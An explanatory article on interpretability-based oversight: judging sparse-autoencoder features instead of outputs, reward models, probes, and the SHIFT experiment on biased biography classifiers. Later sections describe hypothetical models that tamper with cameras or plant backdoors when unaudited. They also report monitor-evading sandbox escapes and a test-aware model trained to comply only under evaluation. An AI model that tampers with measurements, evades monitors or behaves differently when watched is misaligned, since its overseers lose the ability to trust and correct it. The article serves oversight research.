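# Judging a model's internal features instead of its individual outputs

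## What does it mean to judge a feature instead of an output?

Developers of AI systems rely on human judgment to tell good behavior from bad. Usually a person looks at one thing the system produced, or one thing it has to classify, and records an opinion, called an output label, such as that an answer is correct, a message is harmful, or one reply is better than another. Tools for looking inside neural networks also let a person judge a feature, which is one of the internal quantities the system computes with. The person decides whether the system should rely on that feature, and the decision applies to every input on which the feature is active.

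A program that sorts short biographies into professors and nurses can be corrected through its outputs or its features. With output labels, a person reads biographies and writes down the right profession for each. With features, a person finds a quantity inside the program that rises on words like "she" and "her", decides that it shouldn't affect the choice of profession, and switches it off. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) switched off such features in a classifier of this kind, built on a small language model, and removed nearly all of its dependence on gender.

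### Output labels and reward models

When a task has right answers, developers can use output labels directly as training targets. A chatbot's replies mostly have no single right answer, so developers ask people to compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and optimize the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

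The usual reward model, as described by Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(i > j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a person prefers reply i to reply j. If the two replies have equal scores, the probability is one half, and if reply i scores 2 points higher, it is about 0.88. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probability unchanged. For each pair in the data, training reduces −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the rejected reply has the higher score and close to zero when the chosen reply scores much higher. The trained model can score replies that no person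 has read.

Much of a labeler's judgment never reaches the score. Some labelers mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but reward-model training commonly keeps only which reply won. The winning reply may be wrong, just less wrong than the other, and the label doesn't record why the labeler chose it. If labelers lean toward long replies, heavy formatting or flattery, the reward model can learn those leanings too, and Lambert lists all three among the biases that reach finished chatbots. Many teams now have another AI system make the comparisons instead, which is cheaper but still yields one judgment per pair.

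### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. A single entry in that list, called a neuron, typically responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from two hypotheses that would explain this. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of possible states. The second is that they fit in more directions than the space has dimensions by making the directions almost perpendicular instead of exactly so. If both are right, the task is to recover those directions rather than read neurons one at a time.

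A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering them. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on internal states collected from the model. Its first layer turns a state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and its second layer tries to rebuild the original state from that list. The result is a decomposition of the state x:

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

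Each v_i is a direction that stands for one feature and is the same for every input. The number f_i(x) is that feature's activation, or how much of the direction is present in this state. The vector b is a constant offset. The last term, ε(x), is the error, the part of the state that the SAE does not rebuild. Training penalizes both the size of the error and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty drives most activations to zero. The SAE produces these directions without a list of concepts to look for, and people work out afterwards what they correspond to.

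Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Another responds to tunnels, bridges and train lines. Such an inventory of features can be incomplete. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's states, so the error term could hold up to 35%. In the much smaller model that Marks and colleagues used, the error term held between 1% and 15%. A person judging features cannot judge what is in the error term, because no feature captures it.

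### Probes and concept bottlenecks

Two other tools work in the opposite direction, from an already named concept to the model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained on internal states, usually from labeled examples. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probe designs. The simplest multiplies each token's state by a learned list of weights, averages the results over the prompt, converts the average to a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. This takes little extra computation, since the model has to compute its internal states anyway. The work informed probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

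A probe somewhat combines judging features with judging outputs. Like an SAE feature, it reads a direction inside the model, but that direction comes from labels on individual examples, so the probe is limited by those examples. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) defines a concept bottleneck model as one that first predicts a set of concepts specified by people, then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. A model of this kind that sorts biographies by profession might first predict "treats patients", "publishes research" and "teaches courses", then choose a profession from those three results. Whoever chooses the concepts has in effect judged the features before training begins, and gender is not among them unless someone includes it.

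In practice, concept bottleneck models have a known weakness called leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the predicted concepts carry extra information about the input and the final stage comes to depend on that information. The standard design also needs a label for every concept on every training image, although later variants don't. The design's best-known advantage is that a user can replace a wrongly predicted concept with the true value and get a corrected answer. But this repairs only one prediction on one input, so in scope it is more like an output label than a judgment about a feature.

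### The description and the verdict

A person who judges an SAE feature supplies a description and a verdict, which are easy to confuse. The description is a short text about what the feature responds to or causes, such as "female pronouns". The verdict is a decision about whether the model should rely on the feature for a given task.

A description of a feature is a factual claim, and its truth doesn't depend on what the model is for. Templeton and colleagues require that the concept be present when the feature is active, and that changing the activation change the model's behavior as the description predicts. A verdict on whether the model should use the feature does depend on the task. A model that classifies people by profession should ignore female pronouns, but a model that has to work out whom "she" refers to needs them. The description and the verdict can also be wrong independently.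 Someone working from a false description may reach a sensible verdict about a feature that does not exist.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) separates describing a feature from measuring whether people favor it. The researchers trained SAEs on datasets of human comparisons, using a separate text-embedding model's numerical summaries of the replies, so the features belong to the data and not to any chatbot's internals. A language model wrote each feature's description after seeing five pairs of replies on which the feature was strong. A second model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if that model's answers correlated with the feature's actual values. They then estimated which features the labelers favored. On Chat Arena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, refusing the user's request lowered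 a reply's win rate by 31 points. Neither the presence of refusals in the data nor the voters' dislike of them settles whether a developer should train a chatbot to refuse less.

Either part can be automated. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a language model to pick out the features unrelated to the task so that researchers can remove them. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, drops the language model judge because of its cost and possible bias, and instead selects features by their measured effect on a probe.

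A newer technique doesn't use fixed features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an internal state into text and another to rebuild the state from that text. Anthropic's companion piece for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the motive, which is that an SAE's outputs still need interpreting. The new text is easier to read, but each passage describes a single state. There is no lasting feature to judge, so the reader must again judge case by case.

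### Four ways to reuse a verdict

A verdict on a feature has no effect until someone changes the system to apply it. The most direct way is to switch the feature off, which is called ablation. Marks and colleagues set the activation of each rejected feature to zero, which removes its term from the sum above, and the rest of the model runs on what remains.

A judgment about a feature can also be expressed as a weight in a score. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model whose score is a weighted sum, r = Σ z_i w_i, where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. One feature, which a language model described as harmful actions and advice, has a weight of −0.000877. Another, described as ethical considerations, has a weight of +0.000706. A developer who finds the penalty on harmful advice too light can scale up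 that weight without changing the score of any text on which the feature is inactive. The starting weights come from ordinary preference labels, so the developer edits a set of judgments instead of writing one from scratch. With a conventional reward model, a developer can subtract a feature's score s from the reward during training, r′ = r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the correction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to stop a chatbot from picking up habits that merely accompany preferred replies.

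Flagging uses the feature as a warning sign without changing the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that misbehave in many contexts after training on bad data from one narrow area, such as insecure code. A feature described as a "toxic persona" was active in all the misaligned models in the study, and it sometimes revealed the problem before tests of the models' outputs did. Flagging can also produce false positives. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

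Finally, developers can use a verdict on a feature to change the training data. Bhalla and colleagues remove or give less weight to examples where an unwanted concept explains the labelers' preference. Movva and colleagues used the feature for refusals to find comparisons where voters had preferred harmful replies, and relabeled them. Here the developer uses the feature to find bad output labels, but still trains on output labels.

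### What carries the judgment to new inputs

One verdict on a feature can affect a million inputs, but a label on an output can also affect more than the input it was given for. Developers use reward models to extend a limited set of human choices to replies that no labeler will ever see. The difference is that output labels reach new cases through a reward model, while a verdict on a feature applies wherever that feature is active.

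Training on output labels produces a learned function, but many functions can fit the same labels, and training settles on one of them. Suppose every nurse in the training biographies is a woman and every professor is a man. A function based on pronouns then fits the labels as well as one based on job duties, and another thousand biographies of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

A person's verdict on a feature applies wherever the feature is active, whether or not the person would have agreed in that particular case, and has no effect elsewhere. Before acting on the feature, a developer can run it over a large body of text to see where it is active, which is an advantage over a function that combines everything into a single score. But when the feature activates depends on how the model and then the SAE were trained, so those cases are not guaranteed to match the feature's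 description.

### Where the feature route can fail

A person judging the biography sorter's features can go wrong at four steps: finding the features that matter, describing them, judging them, and applying the result.

The search for features fails if the sorter picks up gender through something the SAE never isolated, because that information sits in the error term. It also fails if it overlooks a feature. Testing every feature by switching it off would take too long, so Marks and colleagues approximate the effects. The approximation that needs the least compute underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers, so they used one that needs more.

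To describe a feature, researchers looked at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words whose probability changes most when it is turned off. The strongest examples may not be typical. A feature that seems to represent female pronouns when it is highly active could respond to hospital vocabulary when it is less active.

A feature can be hard to judge even when its description is accurate. For example, a feature for maternity wards provides legitimate evidence about whether a person is a nurse, but it also correlates with being a woman. Two careful people could disagree about whether the sorter should use it.

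Switching off features can also go wrong. An SAE may split one concept among several narrow features, so Bhalla and colleagues group features into clusters before showing them to a user. Switching off one pronoun feature achieves little if three others carry the same information, but switching off too many can remove something the sorter needs to recognize a nurse. Marks and colleagues therefore allow for further training after the ablation to recover some of the lost accuracy.

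## Why would anyone judge features when outputs can be checked?

The argument for judging features applies when two models give the same outputs on everything a person can check, but reach them by different means and behave differently elsewhere. When a person can check the outputs, and the checked cases resemble the ones that matter, there is little reason to judge the features. People mostly care about what the model does, and a feature's description or the verdict on it can be wrong in ways that a direct check of an answer cannot.

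Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made this case in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (2024). He uses the term cognition-based oversight for evaluating a model by whether it carries out the intended computation instead of whether it has the intended inputs and outputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Behavioral study treats a model f as a black box and works from pairs (x, f(x)) on a finite set of test inputs, while mechanistic study examines the activations and parameters that produce f(x).

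Marks gives two examples of models that would pass a behavioral check without deserving to. In one, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers score it by whether the diamond appears on the vault camera. A system that stops thieves scores well, but so does one that hides a theft by tampering with the camera. In the other, a model writes secure code when it expects a close audit and inserts subtle backdoors when it doesn't. Marks does not claim that either has happened, but he thinks models of the first kind are plausible enough to pose a 5–10% chance of existential catastrophe.

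Most proposals for such cases try to get more information from the outputs. Developers might have two models debate which answer is better, or ask a model to break its work into steps that a person can verify. Marks instead assumes that no such method distinguishes the good model from the bad one, which leaves only their internals to judge.

### Two classifiers with the same outputs

Two chatbots almost never produce exactly the same text, so for them "identical behavior" would mean "no difference that the judge can evaluate". Marks avoids this vagueness by restricting the problem to classifiers, whose outputs can be exactly the same.

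A task described in ordinary language, such as "sort these biographies by profession", implies a distribution D of inputs x with right answers y. Part of that distribution is ambiguous. On this part, D_a, two classifiers always agree:

C1(x) = C2(x) for every x in D_a

The two classifiers disagree elsewhere in D, and one is more accurate over D as a whole. The overseer has to find out which one, using inputs from D_a and the internal states of both classifiers. The overseer can't see the right answer for any input on which the classifiers disagree, since that would make the problem trivial.

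In the biography sorter example, D_a contains only male professors and female nurses. One classifier sorts by profession and the other sorts by gender. The full distribution also contains female professors and male nurses.

In the hard version of the problem, the overseer never sees a task input from outside D_a. The relaxed version supplies such inputs without the correct answers, so the overseer could see that the classifiers disagree about a biography but not which one is right. Both versions allow general unlabeled data, including the text used to train the underlying language model. Marks would rather see progress on the hard version, because he doubts that developers can count on having many inputs from outside D_a.

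### Why more output labels do not help

Suppose an overseer begins with some odds that a trained model is C1 and not C2, then collects n labeled examples from D_a. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are

P(C1 | data) / P(C2 | data) = P(C1) / P(C2) × Π P(y_i | x_i, C1) / P(y_i | x_i, C2)

Each factor in the product compares how well the two classifiers predict one label. The classifiers give the same output on every x_i, so every factor is 1 and the odds don't change, however large n is. Any training loss computed from the outputs is also the same for both. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained on biographies like these had mostly learned gender.

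Models that score almost equally well on familiar inputs can treat new inputs very differently. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small classifiers on the same million labeled strings of parentheses. The classifiers differed in their number of layers, other training settings and random starting points. Every string labeled true had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every string labeled false failed both conditions. All the classifiers reached at least 99% accuracy on further strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested. Some classifiers accepted nearly all of them, as a counting rule would, and others rejected most of them, as a nesting rule would. A small group went by whether the first symbol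 was an opening parenthesis, though they did not use this shortcut on familiar strings.

The argument holds only if the two signals always coincide. Even one correctly labeled biography of a female professor helps distinguish them, and a developer who suspects the problem can look for more. Such biographies are easy to find, so they make a convenient toy case but a weak reason to judge internal features. In a later discussion, Marks said that most of the value he expects from interpretability lies in settings whose structure makes the distinguishing data very hard to get, and only about 35% in discovering problems nobody anticipated. Another participant doubted that such settings would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating the data as they would into interpretability. Much of the disagreement over cognition-based oversight is about whether such settings exist in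 practice, and toy experiments cannot settle it because their designers withhold data they could have supplied.

### Measurement tampering

In Marks's vault example, the data might really be missing. Each input combines information about the situation (sensor readings and the system's planned actions) with a measurement (whether the diamond appears on camera). The right answer y is whether the diamond is actually in the vault. In the ambiguous part of the data, the measurement is accurate. A good classifier predicts whether the diamond is there, while a bad one predicts whether the camera shows it. Their predictions differ only when someone has tampered with the camera.

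Collecting labels for those inputs is harder than finding female professors. The labeler needs another way to learn where the diamond is, and such a way may not exist if the tampering is good enough. A developer could stage some thefts, but a capable system might tamper in ways that don't resemble the staged cases.

Marks expects the features to be much easier to judge. The bad classifier predicts what the camera shows, so it has to represent cameras on every input, even when nothing is wrong, while the good classifier has less need to. Someone who finds the features that most influence each classifier's output and reads their descriptions should notice that one classifier depends heavily on cameras. They don't need to know where the diamond is on any particular input.

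The contrast may be less clear in practice. A camera image is good evidence about the diamond, so a good classifier could use it too, and a camera feature would then be suspicious only if the classifier relied on it too much. To judge that, the overseer needs to know how much the feature affects the output as well as what it represents. The overseer also needs either a second classifier for comparison or some idea of how much reliance is normal.

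Researchers can test this on the tasks in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The tasks use the relaxed version, with a trusted set in which the measurements are accurate and an untrusted set without right answers. The paper recommends measurement tampering as a test for methods of controlling how models generalize, where those methods apply. Marks wanted interpretability to achieve the best results on this benchmark, and said that if it could not, he would worry about its usefulness elsewhere.

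### "True" and "true according to smart humans"

Marks's other test case comes from eliciting latent knowledge, the research problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true when people cannot check the answer. The task is to sort factual statements into true and false. The good classifier gives the best guess of a model with more knowledge than any person, while the bad one gives the best guess of a smart human. They agree on "Paris is the capital of France" and on everything else that smart people judge reliably, but they can disagree on a statement such as "no input makes this program return that output" if the program is too complicated for people to analyze.

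Output labels do worse here than in the other cases. On the hard statements, the bad classifier by definition predicts the label a smart human would give. If the overseer collected such labels and treated them as correct, the odds in the formula above would shift toward the bad classifier.

Judging features may not help the overseer either. Marks expects that researchers could find the features that influence each classifier but would fail completely to work out what they represent. Suppose the good classifier has a feature for "true" and the bad one has a feature for "true according to smart humans". To describe them, a person reads the statements on which each is active. Among statements the person can judge, both features are active on the true ones. The features differ only on statements the person cannot judge, so the person cannot tell which feature tracks the truth, and the overseer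 still cannot tell which classifier is the good one.

Marks concludes that the approach helps more in some cases than in others. In the biography experiment, gender features were easy to recognize, but the classifier's behavior did not show whether it relied on gender. With latent knowledge, the features are as hard to judge as the behavior. He thinks measurement tampering is closer to the biography case and that solving it would be almost as useful as solving latent knowledge in general.

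### Are features any easier to judge than behavior?

Marks himself raises a general objection, which the trouble with latent knowledge suggests. If we describe a feature by the inputs that activate it and the outputs it makes more likely, we are still using behavioral evidence, but about a small piece of the model instead of the whole, and that piece may not be easier to understand. Marks thinks this objection is exactly right for latent knowledge. He considers it reasonable but not conclusive as a general claim, since people did recognize the gender features.

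He replies that researchers should understand features by their role in the computation, meaning what activates a feature, which other features it affects and what the model does with the result. One reader of his post gave the example of a question-answering model that might have a feature for how smart the person asking is. Using that feature to choose the wording of an answer is harmless and perhaps helpful, but using it to choose which answer to give is a warning sign. The feature's description and the examples that activate it most strongly could be the same in both cases, so only its role would distinguish them.

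The intermediate steps of a calculation can reveal a difference that the output does not, as Fermat's test for primes shows. To test whether a number n is prime, it picks a smaller number a, divides a^n by n and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, for every choice of a. The test's output therefore cannot distinguish 561 from a prime. The usual way to compute the power is by repeated squaring, and with a = 2 the calculation passes through 2^140, which leaves remainder 67, and then 2^280, which leaves remainder 1. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. Since 67 is neither, 561 is not prime. The 67 is evidence only because its square leaves 1, and only to someone who knows the rule about squares. A person reading a neural network rarely has such a rule, and for some pairs of mechanisms there may be no efficient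 way to tell them apart.

In 2024 the reply was more a research plan than a result. Marks and colleagues had automatically cataloged thousands of feature circuits, which are groups of features that together produce some behavior. But Marks called the work "slapdash" and doubted that all the behaviors were real. He also left open whether knowing every circuit that contains a feature helps a person understand that feature.

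The parentheses experiment gives some support for examining a model's internal features. Li and colleagues studied attention heads, components that set how much a model draws on each earlier token. In some classifiers, a head distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule, from other positions. Classifiers with a head that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. Internal evidence gathered only on strings where all the classifiers agreed therefore helped predict how they would behave on strings where they differed.

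But some heads did the opposite of what their patterns suggested. When Li and colleagues made attention uniform, classifiers whose heads consistently picked out the violations got worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings. Classifiers with another kind of head, which was just as strongly associated with nesting, got better, because those heads had been suppressing the rule whose use they predicted. Someone who inferred from the pattern that the classifier relied on it for nesting would have predicted the behavior correctly but misunderstood the mechanism.

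The same intervention reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average on familiar strings, and its effects there correlated only weakly with its effects on new ones (ρ = 0.24). This is a difficulty for the hard version of Marks's problem, in which an overseer can measure a feature's influence only on the ambiguous data, because a component that looks unimportant there can matter a great deal elsewhere. The experiment used tiny models and attention heads instead of SAE features, so it shows that this problem can occur but not how common it is.

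### Two challenges from readers

Another reader asked whether Marks and colleagues had solved a hard case, since they had used the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, both to train their SAEs and to interpret the features. The Pile must contain female professors and male nurses, the very examples that were supposed to be unavailable. Perhaps the features were easy to describe only because of those examples. If so, the experiment is closer to the relaxed version of the problem.

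Marks replied that he strongly expected the descriptions to be about as good if they were based on the ambiguous biographies alone. Some features were active only on female pronouns, and a person would notice this from any text containing pronouns. The restricted data could not rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered that hypothesis far-fetched. He conceded that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss for larger models and subtler behavior.

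His answer addresses how the features are described but not how they are found. If femaleness and nursing always appeared together in an SAE's training text, the SAE might represent both with a single feature, and a person could not then reject one without the other. Marks's rules permit training on broad unlabeled text, but the result is still limited to concepts that don't always occur together in that text. Gender and profession vary separately all the time, while a camera image and the reality behind it differ less often. For "true" and "true according to smart humans", people may not be able to recognize the texts in which they differ.

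The other objection was that this is not scalable oversight, a term that usually refers to supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to evaluate unaided. A commenter who otherwise liked the proposal argued that scalable oversight means judging a model's actions in a particular episode and does not include predicting whether it would act badly in another. An overseer may fail because the model is already doing something bad that nobody can recognize, or because it is behaving well now but will stop when conditions change. The commenter argued that calling both problems scalable oversight would stretch the term to cover all of AI safety.

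Marks accepted the criticism and edited the post, though he kept the title. He also defended the connection, because he had mainly been thinking of models whose current outputs are bad in ways that are hard to notice. A feature could help there by detecting something specific, such as tampering. A person could also use a feature to decide where to look, though the final judgment would still be about an output. For example, if a model relies on a particular camera in an odd way, someone can examine that camera closely and may find a trick that an ordinary review would have missed.

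### What has changed by 2026

Marks's argument largely leaves out the reasoning that many models now write before they act, which falls between behavior and internals. A person or another model can read this reasoning because it is an output, but it also gives some indication of how the model reached its answer. As long as the reasoning is complete and honest, there is less need to judge features.

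The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release, and in December 2026 it reported that this source of evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concerns monitors, which are typically AI systems that review another system's actions and written reasoning to stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

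The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

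AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a system can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehavior is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

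In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that can recognize a test may behave differently outside it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of Marks's premise for such models. If two hypotheses about a model's aims predict the same distribution of results on a finite set of tests, no rule based on those results can distinguish between them. When a model's behavior can depend on signs that it is being tested, passing shows only that it complies under those test conditions. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama language model to comply perfectly when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit.

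These findings make Marks's starting assumption more realistic than it was in 2024, but they do not show that judging features will work. Santos-Grueiro argues that telling such models apart requires information beyond inputs and outputs, but this does not show that today's features contain enough information. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability can detect faulty reasoning behind correct outputs, provided that its methods find the same mechanisms from one run to the next and are robust to small disturbances. Otherwise, an apparent fault may be noise.

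Even a sound method would have to convince people who did not carry out the analysis. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that others will accept evidence from a model's internals only if it rests at least partly on behavior. Internal reasoning that looks malign could be persuasive if the malign parts also predicted what the model did. In the relaxed version of Marks's problem, an overseer could check whether a suspicious feature predicts where the classifiers disagree. The hard version rules out that check, so a developer who rejected a model because of its features would be asking everyone else to trust the descriptions of those features.

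## Can a person correct a classifier by judging its features?

On one small task, a person can correct a classifier by judging its features. Marks and colleagues started with a classifier that had mostly learned to detect gender instead of profession. They judged 67 of its features, switched off 55, and did some retraining, without writing any new output labels. The resulting classifier was about as accurate as one trained on unbiased data. They call the method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. Critics later showed that the same task has a simpler solution that doesn't involve features, so it remains open whether SHIFT works on problems without such a solution.

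### The biographies

The data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies that records each person's occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues trained their classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier uses Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers left the language model unchanged, averaged its internal state over all the tokens of a biography, and trained a single layer of weights to predict "professor" or "nurse" from that average.

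On the balanced set, this classifier named the right profession 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Marks and colleagues also report a worst-group accuracy of 24.4%, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handled worst. This figure is more informative than overall accuracy, because a classifier that used only gender would still get half of the balanced set right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

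### From half a million features to 67

The experiment used SAEs at 16 points in the model, with about 33,000 features each. Nobody can read half a million features, so the researchers first ranked them by their indirect effect on the classifier:

IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here x is a biography, a is the feature's activation, and m is the classifier's loss, −log C(y|x), which is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high probability. do(a = 0) means switching the feature off. A large positive effect means the classifier does much worse without the feature.

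Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. The gradient provides a shortcut, because one pass forward and one pass back through the model give the slope of the loss with respect to every activation at once:

IE ≈ −a × ∂m/∂a

This assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the activation falls to zero, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a classifier relies on one feature, with loss −log σ(a), and the activation is 5. The classifier is then so confident that a small change in a hardly matters, and the shortcut gives an effect of 0.03. Switching the feature off would really raise the loss by 0.69. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points on the way from zero to the current activation:

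IE ≈ −a × (1/10) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the slope taken at 0, 0.1a, 0.2a, …, 0.9a

In the same example this gives 0.81, which is too high but much closer.

They added up each feature's estimated effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals across biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average was above a threshold. The ranking uses only biographies in which a female pronoun and a nursing qualification are equally good evidence, so it can show which features the classifier relies on but not which ones it should rely on.

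### The 55 rejected features

The researchers then read the 67 features one by one. They rejected one that was active on female-related words in biographies of women and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that was active on "RN" and "nurse". Marks and colleagues describe many of the features as detecting gendered pronouns or names, and only a few as related to professions. The researchers kept 12 and set the activations of the other 55 to zero. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, they rejected 43 of 46 features.

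Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove unwanted signals that nobody has identified in advance. But the people who judged the features had built the training set and knew what was wrong with it. An outsider would probably have noticed features this plain too, but Marks and colleagues did not test SHIFT with one.

An optional last step is to retrain the final layer of weights on the same male professors and female nurses, with the rejected features still switched off. The labels still match both gender and profession, but if switching off those features has removed most of the information about gender, the retrained layer has to use profession to fit them.

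The table shows accuracy on the balanced set, in percent.

| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Features removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
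| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, most of the correction came from switching off the features, which reduced the match between the classifier's answers and gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. After retraining, the classifier matched the profession accuracy of the one trained on balanced data, though its accuracy on the worst group was still about three points lower.

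On Gemma, the ablation removed the dependence on gender just as thoroughly, but the resulting classifier had a worst-group accuracy of only 50.0%. Retraining on the original output labels raised that to 92.9%. Those labels had not been enough to separate profession from gender, but removing the misleading signal based on the verdicts on features allowed the classifier to learn profession from them.

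To test their verdicts, Marks and colleagues also used the balanced set to find the features that contributed most to predicting gender, and removed the same number of those instead. On Pythia, this gave the same average accuracy as human judgment but a lower worst-group accuracy. On Gemma, it did slightly better than human judgment. So reading the features worked about as well as selecting them with the balanced set, which SHIFT is meant to work without.

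### Neurons and concept words

Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT on individual neurons for comparison, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to tokens containing capital letters or numbers. It was unclear whether this had more to do with gender or profession. Raters recruited from a community of machine learning researchers scored the features that mattered most to this classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability and the corresponding neurons at 36.0.

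Even when the researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons, so that no person had to interpret them, the results were much worse than with SAE features. On Gemma, accuracy on the worst group fell to 5.6%. The neurons that carried gender also helped the classifier recognize professions, so removing them damaged that ability. SAE features separated gender from profession well enough that removing the gender features left profession recognition mostly intact.

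The concept bottleneck was a stronger competitor. To build it, the researchers chose 20 words related to the task, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "sabbatical". They measured how closely the language model's internal state for each biography pointed in the same direction as its internal state for each word, then trained a classifier on the resulting 20 numbers.

The concept bottleneck did worse than SHIFT on Pythia, where its answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time. Leakage is one possible reason, since a small model's representation of "nurse" may itself partly encode being female. On Gemma, the concept bottleneck did far better than SHIFT without retraining, and five or six points worse than SHIFT with retraining. The second comparison is fairer, because the concept bottleneck also learns its weights after the restriction is in place. Choosing 20 words is less work than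 reading 46 features, so some developers might accept the worse result. But someone has to be able to say beforehand what the right answer depends on, which is easy when telling nurses from professors and harder when judging whether a reply is helpful.

### Deleting the words instead

A language model begins by looking up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding of "she" is the same in every sentence, so a feature found in the embeddings can do little more than recognize particular words. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, which Marks co-wrote, reports in an appendix that SHIFT reached 86% accuracy on Pythia using only embedding features and 88% using features from the whole model.

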